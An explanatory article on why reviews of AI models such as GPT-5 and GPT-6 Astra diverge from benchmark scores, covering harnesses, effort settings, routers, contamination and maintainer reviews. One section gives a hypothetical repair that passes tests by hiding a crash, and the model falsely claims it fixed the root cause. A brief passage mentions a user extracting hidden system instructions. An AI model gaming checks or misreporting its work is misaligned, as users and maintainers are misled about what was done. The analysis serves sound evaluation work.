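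Willison had little time with Fable, but his review of it was the more informative one. He could describe a substantial piece of work, publish the result, and report what it cost, and readers with access could try the same things that day. This comparison can't isolate the effect of early access, because the models came from different companies and Willison may have had more time to write in June. A reviewer's personal tests can also become saturated, as a benchmark can. Willison ran into this difficulty with both models, struggling to explain what made GPT-5.5 good and writing that the challenge with Fable was finding tasks it couldn't do.

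## Differences in the version and settings tested

Willison, OpenAI's benchmark staff and the public all used GPT-5 in August 2025, but they did not all use the same system. What a ChatGPT user gets depends on four things: the model snapshot, the level of reasoning effort, the harness, and the product's rules about which model answers and how often. A review or benchmark score for "GPT-5" can come from a setup that differs from the user's in any of these.

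### Snapshots

OpenAI's late changes to GPT-6.2 Astra might explain its negative early reviews, as Keverenge suggested. But a preview can also be a fair guide to the released model. Before GPT-5 came out, programmers could try versions of it, named Horizon Alpha and Horizon Beta, on OpenRouter, which offers many companies' models. In a small test described in Durner's *OpenAI GPT-5 release*, both versions showed a gender bias when matching names to terms. Durner had not seen this bias in GPT-4o, but the released GPT-5 still showed it at minimal effort.

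Scores can also come from a different version of a model than the one released. In 2025, critics accused Meta of publishing results for its Llama 4 model from an internal build instead of the public one. Yann LeCun, for years Meta's chief AI scientist, later said the company had fudged the results, according to TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. Mismatches can also arise innocently when a developer retests its older models. In the GPT-6 Astra system card, OpenAI warns that its figures for earlier models may come from later versions of them and may differ from the figures it published at launch. A reader could therefore find two different but correct scores for GPT-5.6 Sol on the same benchmark.

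### Reasoning effort

GPT-5's rank depended heavily on its effort setting. In a post that Willison quoted two days after the launch, Mollick pointed out that Artificial Analysis ranked GPT-5 first at high effort but below GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, at minimal effort. *GPT-5s Are Alive*, Mowshowitz's series of posts on the launch, quotes Hylak as saying that minimal effort made GPT-5 behave like a completely different model.

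Secondhand reports of benchmark scores often omit the reasoning setting. The DeepLearning.AI article *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence* includes it for competition mathematics, where GPT-5 scored 94.6% and o3 scored 88.9%, both at high effort. The article also reports that GPT-5 beat o3 on a creative writing benchmark, 90.30 to 87.65, but notes that GPT-5's reasoning level is unspecified. A reviewer who disliked GPT-5's fiction at the default level might be contradicting that score or might have used a weaker setting than the benchmark did.

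A score can come from a reasoning level that customers cannot use. After the GPT-6 Astra launch, OpenAI revised one of GPT-5.6 Sol's results on a hacking benchmark. According to TNW, the new figure reflected a reasoning level that is not commercially available for Sol. OpenAI said it was looking into changing the figure back.

### The harness: ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games without instructions, so a player has to discover the rules and the goal by trying things. ARC Prize, the foundation that built it, first had about 500 members of the public play the games. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions taken by the people who finished it, and a model's score depends on how its number of actions compares with that baseline.

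GPT-5.6 Sol's official ARC-AGI-3 score was only 7.8%. This puzzled OpenAI because Sol had beaten much longer video games, so the company reviewed Sol's attempts. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), published in July, attributes the low score to two features of the official harness. The harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after every action. Sol could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters, so Sol could no longer see its early moves.

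OpenAI replaced both features with retained reasoning and compaction, which it uses in ChatGPT and Codex. Retained reasoning keeps the model's earlier thinking in the conversation, and compaction summarises a long conversation instead of cutting off its beginning. On the benchmark's public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester would have scored 48%.

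When GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026, ARC Prize tested it both ways on games that it does not publish. In the standard harness, the model chooses which notes to carry forward. The other harness, called the Provider Adapter, uses retained reasoning and compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the score and the cost of each run, with costs rounded here to the nearest thousand dollars:

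| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, standard harness | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

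The choice of harness affected Astra's score far more than the effort setting did. With effort set to none, Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter, 34 points more than its best result in the standard harness. The adapter also cost less at every effort level. Scores in the adapter barely changed between effort levels, and the small lead of "high" over "max" may well be due to chance.

In the standard harness, scores varied widely with reasoning effort but didn't consistently rise with it. Astra scored twice as high with no reasoning as with low reasoning, possibly because a model with no private reasoning does more of its thinking in its visible notes, which the standard harness keeps. The run at max effort cost about half as much as the run with no reasoning, probably because a player who understands a game needs fewer moves to finish it.

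OpenAI's launch announcement featured Astra's 99.9%, and many news reports set it beside Sol's 7.8%. TNW admits that its own launch coverage did too. The comparison is misleading because Astra's score came from the adapter and Sol's from the standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% in the standard harness, which reduces the gap from 92 points to 55. Sol's 38.3% can't replace a matching adapter score because it comes from the public games, where Sol also did better in the official harness. If the two settings had tripled Sol's 7.8% as well, it would have scored about 22%, some 77 points behind Astra. Astra scored far higher than Sol by any of these measures, but the popular comparison credited the model with gains that came partly from the software around it.

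On launch day, before he had tried Astra, Willison reported the result properly in one sentence, giving both scores, both costs and the difference between the harnesses. OpenAI had changed the score in its announcement shortly before publication. The draft it sent to journalists under embargo gave 98.6%, which matches the run at max effort, while the published version gave 99.9%, which matches the run at high effort. A journalist who wrote from the draft would have had a different score from the one on the live page for what looked like the same test.

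ARC Prize argues that its standard harness makes comparisons between companies fair because it gives every developer's model the same minimal interface. It also believes that a future AI with human-level general intelligence should be able to solve the games under those conditions, deciding for itself what to write down. OpenAI argues that it trains its models to work with access to their earlier reasoning and that ChatGPT and Codex provide this access, so a test that discards the reasoning puts the models under a handicap that users of those products never encounter.

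Both arguments are sound, and ARC Prize now publishes both results. The standard harness is better for ranking developers, since a specially built harness can raise the scores of other companies' models too. According to TNW, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% on the benchmark, then cleared all the levels with a harness built by Nvidia. The adapter result better reflects what a reviewer will experience in Codex.

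Reviewers who use other software may get something closer to the standard harness without knowing it. OpenAI advises programmers to use its newer Responses API, where the two settings are available, instead of its older Chat Completions API. Similar trouble followed the release of GPT-5. The day after the launch, Hylak complained that everyone had just replaced the name of Anthropic's Sonnet with "gpt-5" in their products, and said that wasn't enough. On Cursor's forum, a user who started a thread titled *GPT 5 is really bad (at least in Cursor)* found the model slow and forgetful, and wrote that, judging by the benchmarks, it must work well, but not in Cursor. We can't tell from one complaint whether the model or Cursor's harness was at fault, but the user was right to limit the verdict to Cursor.

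### The product: GPT-5's router

Until August 2025, ChatGPT users chose a model from a menu. GPT-5 replaced the menu with a router. *GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2025) lists the models behind it: a fast main model, a slower reasoning model called "thinking", mini versions of both, and a "pro" version of the thinking model. The router sent a request to a thinking model if the request seemed to need deeper reasoning. Users could encourage this by adding words such as "think harder".

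The router was unpredictable even when it worked. Mollick found that GPT-5 treated one of his requests as an easy problem about two-thirds of the time. He warned that someone who asked "GPT-5" a question might get the best AI available or one of the worst, and that the model could change within a single conversation. Paying subscribers could avoid this by selecting the thinking model themselves, but they had to know it was worth doing.

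GPT-5's router broke on launch day, 7 August. The next day Altman admitted, in a post that Willison reproduced, that it had been down "for a chunk of the day" and had made GPT-5 seem "way dumber". An OpenAI employee known as Roon told one disappointed user that the fault was sending requests to the wrong model. Users did not see this happening, since all their answers appeared under the name "GPT-5". The Star's *OpenAI's GPT-5 met with mixed reviews, confusion in first day* (2025) reported that they were frustrated to find it still making up information.

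Usage limits also affected which model people got. The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman responds to GPT-5 backlash, outlines next steps* (2025) reports that subscribers to ChatGPT Plus, which costs $20 a month, could send 100 messages every three hours before being switched to a smaller model. They could select the thinking model for only 200 messages a week. An early tester with higher limits could keep using the strongest version all day, long after a subscriber would have run out.

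Many complaints were about OpenAI withdrawing its older models without warning, not about the router. Some people missed the models as they would a friend. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes whose author said GPT-4o had helped with anxiety and depression and had a warmth that felt human. Others had built their work around a particular model, and their routines no longer worked.

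OpenAI changed ChatGPT several times within a few days. On 8 August, Altman promised to double the Plus limits, adjust how the router chose between models and let Plus users keep GPT-4o. By the next day, users could pick the thinking model from the main menu and check which model had answered them. On 10 August, Altman said that paying users would get 3,000 reasoning messages a week, 15 times the original allowance. OpenAI also added a choice of "auto", "thinking", "fast" and "pro" modes, according to Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT users revolt over GPT-5 release*. This brought back much of the menu the router was meant to replace. A review from 7 August and one from 12 August could therefore describe quite different products, even if the underlying models had not changed.

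OpenAI continued to use routing when it released GPT-5.1 in November 2025. Willison noted that an "Auto" option would send each request to whichever model seemed best suited to it.

### How much the router explains

The product's normal behaviour probably contributed more to the backlash than the broken router, which was out of action for only part of one day. Altman later said, in figures that Mowshowitz quotes, that the share of free users who used a reasoning model on a given day had risen from under 1% to 7% after GPT-5 came out, and the share of Plus users from 7% to 24%. OpenAI's 74.9% on SWE-bench Verified came from the reasoning model at high effort, so most of the public was judging a different configuration from the one tested.

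Mowshowitz reached a similar conclusion from the reactions he collected and his own use. He considered the thinking model a substantial upgrade over o3 but found the fast one not much better than GPT-4o, apart from its personality. He thought many of the negative reactions could plausibly come from people using the wrong version. But some people who used the right one were still unimpressed. The mathematician Daniel Litt tried both the thinking and pro versions and saw at most a very slight improvement over their predecessors in mathematics, though he found web search much better.

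Hylak's two verdicts are the clearest evidence that the product mattered. As an early tester, he used GPT-5 in his own company's app, Cursor, Codex and Canvas (OpenAI's editing workspace). In his launch-day review with swyx, he called it exceptional at software engineering. The next day he wrote that GPT-5 in ChatGPT was not the same as GPT-5 in the API and that ChatGPT was "really bad right now", though he still called GPT-5 a fantastic model if it had the right harness. He gave both verdicts within about a day, so a change in his taste or standards is unlikely to explain the difference.

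Theo Browne's change of view is harder to interpret. According to Birchtree, he argued in a video after the launch that the GPT-5 then available was not the one he had tested. OpenAI might have changed the snapshot between the preview and the launch, or the snapshot might have been the same but the router, the effort setting or the software he used different. Altman's admission and Hylak's remarks make the second explanation plausible, but they do not rule out a new snapshot. Browne may also have been too enthusiastic at first, as Birchtree suspected.

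Developers can also add hidden instructions before the user's message in a product. Wyatt Walls, a user, claimed to have extracted the instructions for GPT-5's thinking mode. He jokingly paraphrased them as telling the model to read river-crossing riddles carefully and watch out for decimals, which were both popular ways to make GPT-5 look foolish. If he was right, the model would have help with such a riddle when a reviewer used ChatGPT, but not when a programmer used the API.

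### Errors in the developer's settings

Developers sometimes run their own tests with the wrong settings. OpenAI published the GPT-6 Astra system card on 3 September 2026. On 22 September, it revised Astra's results on HealthBench, a benchmark of conversations about health, to correct what it called a misconfiguration in the earlier evaluations. OpenAI did not identify the faulty setting in the change log. During the 19 days before the correction, a reviewer whose experience with health questions did not match the published scores would have been disagreeing with figures that OpenAI later revised.

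Other numbers from the same launch also changed within hours. TNW reports that Fortune compared archived copies of the announcement and found five altered results. Astra's listed hallucination rate went from 4.2% to 2% and back to 4.2%. OpenAI's reported score for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics, went from 87.8% to 78% and then to 83%.

OpenAI told Fortune that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points depending on the snapshot, the harness and the run. A drop of nearly ten points is larger than that variation. Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI, an AI data and evaluation company, was less suspicious, saying that results often shift in the last hours before a launch because the settings are still changing. He suggested that companies say what changed whenever they revise a published figure. OpenAI's note on HealthBench partly does this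 by giving a date and a general reason.

### What reviews and scores need to state

Before anyone can tell whether a review contradicts a score, both have to identify the system tested:

| Layer | An early-access review should state | A published score should state |
|---|---|---|
| Snapshot | The snapshot's name, if known, and the dates of use | The snapshot's name, and whether customers can get it |
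| Reasoning effort | The level behind each example, even if it was the default | The level for every model in the comparison |
| Harness | The software used, such as ChatGPT, Codex or Cursor | The tools, the limits, and what the model can remember between steps |
| Product | The subscription, the mode selected, and any router or usage limit that could have switched models | Whether the result applies to the API, to ChatGPT or to both |

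Reviewers may not be able to fill in the first row, because a developer doesn't have to tell them which snapshot they are using. They can instead save some of their early prompts and answers, then run the same prompts several times on the released model with the same settings. A dozen such comparisons from July and August 2025 would have let Browne's viewers see how much GPT-5 had changed.

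## Differences in the tasks tried

Two people can use the same snapshot of GPT-5, with the same effort setting and harness, and still disagree about it because they gave it different tasks. SWE-bench Verified consists entirely of repairs to existing Python software, while Willison tried GPT-5 on whatever his own work required.

A success rate is an average over tasks, so it depends on the mix of tasks. Suppose model A solves 80% of well-described repairs and 60% of vague requests for new programs, while model B solves 70% and 75%. On a benchmark made up entirely of repairs, A leads by ten points. A reviewer who asks for repairs a fifth of the time and makes vague requests for new programs otherwise will correctly find that B does better, succeeding 74% of the time to A's 64%. A benchmark can also mislead people whose work closely resembles its tasks, if the answers were in the models' training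 data.

### Contamination in SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI no longer reports scores on SWE-bench Verified, on which GPT-5 scored 74.9%, and has urged other developers to stop too. OpenAI announced the decision in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026), 18 months after releasing the benchmark. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the tasks.

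Contamination was one of OpenAI's two reasons. The tasks come from public projects, and many AI developers train their models on such projects' code. OpenAI first saw signs of contamination when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. To pass one of them, a model had to add a parameter called "edit_only" to the Django web framework, though the issue did not explicitly require it. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the fact that Django had introduced this parameter in about version 4.1, which the model had evidently learned in training.

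OpenAI then used GPT-5 to prompt a chat version of GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every task. GPT-5 had access to the solutions, so OpenAI used another model to check that its prompts did not reveal too much. For some tasks, all three models could reproduce the human-written fix or exact details of the description. Gemini could give the new code and the lines the fix changed from a task's ID number alone. This is good evidence that contamination affects models from three companies. But OpenAI published examples rather than a count, so readers can't work out how much contamination changed a score. OpenAI also did not test GPT-5 itself this way.

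Faulty tests were the other reason. OpenAI audited 138 tasks that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, with at least six engineers reviewing each task, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Some tests required details that a correct repair did not need. For example, one imported a function named "get_annotation", a name that is not in the task description, so repairs that used any other name failed. Other tests checked for features that the description did not mention.

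About 82 of the 500 tasks (16%) are faulty. A model that solved every other task and none of these would score about 84%, so the record of 80.9% was already close to the highest score a model could fairly achieve. One of the few ways to exceed that limit is to reproduce the published fixes from training data. OpenAI found evidence that models were more likely to pass a task they had seen in training, because they had information about what the tests required.

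OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. In July, OpenAI estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks were broken too. In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) argues that nobody should publish a ranking without an audit trail, including checks for leaked answers and a second score on any cleaner subset of the tasks. That would help readers of launch announcements, who may now wait many months for an audit. For example, GPT-5's score was half a year old when OpenAI gave up on the earlier benchmark.

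### A new set of tasks for ExploitBench

One way to check for contamination is to write new tasks and run the model again. OpenAI did this before releasing GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, in September 2026. The model had scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known security flaws into working attacks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company then built a second test "due to contamination concerns". The second test used 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript.

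Astra scored 39.0% on the new set, according to OpenAI's launch table. GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous model, scored 78.5% on the original benchmark and 5.5% on the new set.

Contamination may explain some of Astra's 61-point drop, but the new tasks could also be harder. OpenAI notes that some of the 20 flaws may not permit the kind of attack that the test requires, so a perfect score may be impossible. It also attributes Sol's 5.5% to a limit of 300 turns per task, and reports that Sol reached 11.5% when it ran into fewer limits. The check supports the ranking of the two models, because Astra was at least 27 points ahead of Sol on flaws that were much less likely to be in either model's training data.

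Early reviewers with ordinary access could not have checked either score, because OpenAI ran these tests without its production safeguards and the released version of Astra refuses to write exploits. A security researcher who found Astra unhelpful for this work would have been right about the product, even though the 100% score was real.

### Saturation and training for the test

A benchmark also can't distinguish a model that scores 100% from a better one. Differences between models can disappear well below that score. In OpenAI's table, all six models scored between 92.6% and 96.0% on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash was 1.6 points ahead of Claude Fable 5.1. But on Terminal-Bench 4.0, where a model completes jobs by typing commands into a computer, Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 19.1% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. A programmer who tried both would probably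 notice a difference that the science scores don't show.

Harder tasks can separate the models again. In October 2026, the software company Cognition replaced its FrontierCode 1.1 benchmark with one whose model solutions change 67% more files and 89% more lines of code on average. In Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), six models scored between 47.0% and 54.6% on the old version and between 23.9% and 45.5% on the new one. One of them, SWE-2, fell from third place to last. Cognition also raised its grading standards, so larger tasks may not account for the whole change.

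Another company, Specific Labs, uses only private code licensed from businesses, which greatly reduces the risk that a model has seen the answer. In its *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026), the best result was 38.8%, for Fable 5.1 in Anthropic's Claude Code harness. The benchmark has only ten tasks, so a company with different software could easily get a different ranking.

A developer can also raise a score without any leak by training a model on many similar tasks. If the developer expects journalists to quote a benchmark of Python repairs, it can collect or generate thousands of other Python repairs to train the model on. The model gets better at repairing Python code, but it may improve much less at other programming and not at all at planning a trip. Some readers suspected developers of training for Willison's pelican test in a similar way.

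Developers can also tailor the prompt to a test. FrontierCode grades whether a project's maintainers would accept a change, and OpenAI instructed Astra to write "clean, mergeable code" when running it on the benchmark. The company said it had not optimised the wording for FrontierCode and that Astra gets similar instructions in Codex. Codex users should therefore see some of the benefit, but people who use Astra through other software may have to write such an instruction themselves.

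### The choice of benchmarks for a launch

Developers also decide which results to publish. OpenAI's launch table for GPT-6 Astra has 34 rows, excluding alignment tests, and 26 of them include a score for at least one model from another company. Astra led in 20 of the 26, tied in one and trailed in five. Its closest rival, Fable 5.1, has a score in 16 rows, and Astra led in 14 of those.

Astra trailed Fable 5.1 in two rows of OpenAI's table, one of which was the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a combination of many tests. Artificial Analysis scored Astra at 61, five points behind Fable 5.1 and level with GPT-5.6 Sol, the model Astra replaced. In a launch-day passage quoted by Willison, Artificial Analysis added that Astra also trailed Muse Spark 1.3, a new Meta model that OpenAI's table leaves out. Someone who counted rows in the table would have called Astra the best model available,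 even though it scored no higher on the index than its predecessor.

OpenAI published the unflattering index scores, and there were legitimate reasons for some gaps in the table. For instance, it left Claude Fable out of three biology and chemistry tests because the model refused most of the questions. But several rows come from OpenAI's internal tests of design, data science and database work, which outsiders cannot rerun. Eight of the 34 rows compare Astra only with Sol, so they can show progress within OpenAI but not a lead over other companies.

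Rankings on an outside index also depend on how the index is built. Six days after the launch, Artificial Analysis (2026) scored Astra at 53, level with Fable 5.1 and six points ahead of Sol. Sol's score had fallen from 61 to 47, so the index had evidently changed. OpenAI's table cites version 4.1.1. Artificial Analysis says version 4.3.2 combines ten tests, including Terminal-Bench 4.0 and tests of office work and factual knowledge. The same independent company produced both rankings within a week, so independence alone does not settle which model is better.

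The component scores are more useful to a reader with a particular job in mind. In Artificial Analysis' own runs, Astra beat Sol by 19 points on Terminal-Bench 4.0, and its hallucination rate on a test of factual knowledge was 51%, compared with Sol's 92%. Astra did worse than Sol on GDPval-AA, which covers tasks from 44 occupations, possibly because it stopped sooner, taking 24 turns per task to Sol's 45. On DeepSWE, a programming benchmark, OpenAI's table has Astra ahead by 74.1% to 72.7%, but Artificial Analysis found Sol ahead by 72% to 68%.

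### GPT-5 and scientific papers

OpenAI opened its GPT-5 launch announcement for developers with two programming scores, 74.9% on SWE-bench Verified and 88% on Aider polyglot. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 scored almost the same on SWE-bench Verified, at 74.5%, according to *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence*. The gap between the two models was much larger when Sayash Kapoor, a researcher at Princeton University, and his colleagues tested them on a different kind of technical work.

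*CORE-Bench Hard* measures whether a model can reproduce the results of published scientific papers. The model gets a paper's code and must install any other software it needs, run the code and answer questions about the output. GPT-5 solved 12 of the 45 tasks (26.67%) and Claude Opus 4.1 solved 23 (51.11%). Running the benchmark cost $31.76 with GPT-5 and $412.42 with Opus 4.1, or about $2.65 and $18 per solved task.

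Tangermann's *Evidence Grows That GPT-5 Is a Bit of a Dud* presented the result as one sign that the model was a disappointment. It quoted Kapoor as saying that other models mostly outperformed GPT-5 in the team's tests but that GPT-5 was really cheap. That low price might have made it the better choice for someone with a thousand papers to screen, though accuracy matters most to someone who has to reproduce one difficult paper.

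Kapoor's team ran GPT-5 at medium effort, whereas OpenAI used high effort for its launch scores, so GPT-5 might have solved more papers at the higher setting. But Opus 4.1's score fell to 42.22% in a run with a larger reasoning budget, although a drop of four tasks could be chance.

The harness may also have lowered GPT-5's score. The team used a standard one to compare models from different companies. In December 2025, *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* reported that a later model, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 42% in that harness and 78% in Anthropic's own. Correcting grading errors raised the result to 95%, and the team declared the benchmark solved. But Opus 4.1 did better in the standard harness than in Anthropic's, so GPT-5 might not have scored higher in Codex.

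Even a solved benchmark covers only part of the work it represents. The team left out papers whose code took more than 45 minutes to run and asked for specific results rather than everything in the paper. A model may still fail when a scientist gives it a whole paper with a week-long computation.

### How people vibe-test

Because benchmarks differ from their own work, many users test models themselves. *From Feelings to Metrics* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 51 volunteers, recruited through sites such as X and Reddit, about this practice, which it calls vibe-testing. Of these, 82% had done it, most often by trying tasks from their own work or comparing two models' answers side by side. When judging answers, 92% looked for correctness, 59% for clarity and 41% for how well the answer fitted their way of working.

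The survey also found that 86% of respondents had encountered a model that felt significantly different from what its benchmark scores suggested. Nearly all the respondents were AI specialists or other technical people, and 92% used AI every day, so the experience is common among enthusiasts. The figure doesn't measure how often it happens or whether the models felt better or worse than their scores.

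The team also collected 40 public comparisons of models from YouTube, Reddit, blogs and news sites. Each had to name a model, describe at least one concrete task and give a subjective judgement. The team searched for words such as "feels" and "vibes" and chose the reports for variety, so the collection shows what vibe-testing can look like rather than what is typical. Language models picked out the individual tests and the criteria behind them, and the researchers checked the results by hand.

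They used these two sources to define vibe-testing as evaluating a language model by interacting with it and adapting both the input and the criteria for judging the output. It is meant to capture practical usefulness and user experience that standard benchmarks may miss. The input can vary in seven ways, including the type of task, its complexity, how much the prompt leaves unsaid and whether it comes with reference material. Evaluators can judge the output on 11 dimensions, including correctness, clarity, tone, reliability and how hard the model is to steer.

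Willison tried GPT-5 on his own work and judged it by his own standards, whereas a fixed benchmark uses the same tasks and scoring criteria for every model.

### An experiment with four imaginary users

Itzhak and colleagues then tested whether adapting the prompts and criteria to different users can change which model does better. They invented four personas: a beginner, an intermediate learner, an AI researcher and an advanced developer. The beginner was a student with little Python experience who wanted clear explanations, while the advanced developer wanted efficient solutions with little guidance. Each persona had a profile of the prompts it would write and weights from 1 to 5 for the qualities it valued in an answer.

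The researchers took 100 short programming exercises from each of two benchmarks. A language model rewrote each exercise as the persona might have asked it, and two competing models answered. If only one answer passed the benchmark's tests, it won. If both or neither passed, other language models compared the answers from the persona's point of view, and the persona's weights decided the winner. These judges saw each pair in both orders because a model may favour whichever answer comes first.

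As a control, the team paraphrased the exercises without adding anything about the user, for example by putting "Perform the following task:" in front. If any rewording could change the ranking, these neutral versions would change it too.

One of the contests was between GPT-5.1 and GPT-OSS-20B, a much smaller OpenAI model. The table gives GPT-5.1's win rate on exercises from one of the benchmarks, MBPP+:

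| Persona | Original prompt | Neutral paraphrase | Personalised prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.77 |
| Intermediate learner | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.55 |
| AI researcher | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.43 |
| Advanced developer | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.58 |

GPT-5.1 won 3% of comparisons for the beginner with the original prompts and 77% with personalised prompts. Neutral paraphrases barely changed the results, so the reversal probably came from what the personalised prompts revealed about the user. GPT-5.1 tends to give a short solution unless the prompt calls for something else, while GPT-OSS-20B explains its code like a tutor. Once the prompt made clear that a beginner was asking, GPT-5.1 could adjust its answer.

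The criteria mattered as much as the prompts. The beginner and the advanced developer started from the same original prompts, but GPT-5.1 won 3% of the time by the beginner's standards and 91% by the developer's. The exercises were also short, and when both models solve an exercise, their solutions differ only in style.

The effect of personalisation varied between contests. GPT-5.1's win rate against the older GPT-4o rose from 0.09 to 0.94 for the beginner. In a contest between a larger and a smaller version of Alibaba's Qwen3, the beginner's result stayed at 0.54. Personalisation helped GPT-5.1 with three of the four personas in the table but reduced its lead with the advanced developer.

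The human evidence for the reversals is weak. Six graduate students judged a sample of 32 comparisons, 24 with original prompts and eight with personalised ones. They agreed with the model judges 89% of the time on the original prompts. Agreement was low on the personalised prompts, and the researchers call that part of the check inconclusive. The sample also did not include the contest between GPT-5.1 and GPT-OSS-20B. Both models were among the three judges of their own contest, so the 0.77 figure may partly reflect the judges' preferences.

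Personalising a prompt also changes its length, context and constraints, so the study can't show which of these mattered. It is good evidence that a benchmark's bare wording can hide differences users care about, but real beginners might prefer GPT-5.1 much less often.

### The weaknesses of reviewers' tasks

A reviewer's own tasks have a clear advantage over a public benchmark because a model is unlikely to have seen the answers. But reviewers usually try far too few tasks to compare models reliably. If one model can do 75% of a reviewer's tasks and another can do 60%, the better model will tie or lose about three times in ten when each is given ten tasks. That 15-point gap is larger than most gaps between rival models in OpenAI's launch table.

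Reviewers also like tasks that make a good demonstration. swyx and ben praised GPT-5 for "one-shotting" software, or producing it from a single prompt. A new app is easy to show to readers, and the model doesn't have to avoid breaking existing code or follow a team's conventions. Cognition, which sells a programming agent called Devin, finds that models struggle to infer what users want, follow unstated constraints and foresee the long-term consequences of a change. A single-prompt demonstration tests little of this, so a model that produces an impressive game can still be frustrating to use on a ten-year-old accounting system.

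Too much of the evidence comes from programming. Reviewers like the five developers at OpenAI's GPT-5 preview may miss changes that matter to everyone else, and GPT-6 Astra is a good example. A programmer who moved from Sol to Astra would probably have noticed that Astra was much better at the command line. On GDPval-AA, which covers a mix of occupations, Astra scored about 45 Elo points below Sol. By the usual formula, this means judges would prefer Sol's work about 56% of the time. Even a reviewer who spent a few days on office work would not notice so small a difference.

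## Differences in what counts as success

SWE-bench Verified counts a bug fix by GPT-5 as a success if the tests pass. A programmer may judge the same fix differently, because they also have to read the new code, approve it and maintain it.

### A repair that passes every test

In the SymPy task from SWE-bench Verified, a good repair changes the few lines that made the kernS function crash. Suppose a model instead leaves those lines alone and adds code that catches the crash and sends the expression to SymPy's ordinary parser. The function now returns 2\*x/(x-1), so the new test passes, and the old tests still pass because the function treats every expression that didn't crash before as it used to. Suppose the model also reformats 300 unrelated lines in the same file and tells the user that it has fixed the root cause.

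The benchmark counts this as a solved task. A maintainer, one of the people who decide what goes into a project, would almost certainly reject the code. The faulty lines are still there, and the new code will hide any similar mistake later. The maintainer also has to read 300 irrelevant changes to find the few that matter, and the model's account of its work is false. The tests miss all of this because they only check what the code does with particular inputs. They also don't cover everything the software does, since Epoch AI describes the tests that must keep passing as a selection from the project's full set.

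Some of what annoys users is not in the code. SWE-bench Verified involves no user, so a model loses no points if it would ask a real user needless questions. The score also leaves out the time a person would spend watching the model, correcting it and checking the result. A model that fails a task gets zero whether it reports that it could not finish or claims to be done, although an accurate report could keep its user from releasing broken software.

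### Maintainers' verdicts on AI-written code

In March 2026, METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do, published a study of how often project maintainers reject AI-written code that passes automatic tests. It paid four active maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, three projects in the SWE-bench Verified benchmark, to review 296 AI-written changes, 265 of which had passed the tests. The changes came from Epoch AI's runs of five models on 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks.

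The maintainers reviewed the changes on GitHub, as they normally would, without being told whether a person or a model had written them. They accepted each change or asked for revisions, and gave their main reason. METR told them not to object to missing tests, which favored the models.

Maintainers are not perfectly consistent, so METR also gave them 47 of the original human fixes to review, all of which the projects had already accepted. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted would score 50%.

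After this adjustment, the maintainers' acceptance rates were still about 24 percentage points below the automatic scores on average. Roughly half of the changes that passed the tests would not have gone into the project. Without the adjustment, the gap was about 35 points. Some of the rejected changes had poor style or ignored the project's conventions, and some broke other code or did not properly fix the reported fault.

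The study also shows that models with nearly equal scores can differ in ways users notice. GPT-5 passed the tests on 61 of the 95 tasks, Claude Opus 4 on 60 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 63, but METR found GPT-5 substantially weaker than the Anthropic models on code quality. A programmer who preferred Claude's code in 2025 could have been right despite the similar scores.

Benchmark scores can overstate or understate progress. Opus 4 passed nine more tasks than the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but the share of its work that maintainers would accept barely rose, because many of the extra passes had poor code quality. Sonnet 4.5 passed only three more tasks than Opus 4, but its code was better. Someone moving from Opus 4 to Sonnet 4.5 might have reported a clear improvement even though the benchmark score rose only slightly.

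METR does not conclude that the models could not write acceptable code. Each had one attempt, whereas a human contributor usually revises the work after getting comments, and METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the problems. The human baseline is also uncertain, since the maintainers may have recognised some of the old repairs. They also reviewed the code without the usual automatic checks.

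The tasks in the sample were also small, with human repairs changing about 17 lines on average. In an earlier study, METR's own staff reviewed one model's work on 18 tasks whose human solutions averaged more than 500 lines. Of the four changes they examined that passed the tests, none was ready to merge. Four changes are too few to estimate a rate, but larger changes leave more room for faults that tests miss.

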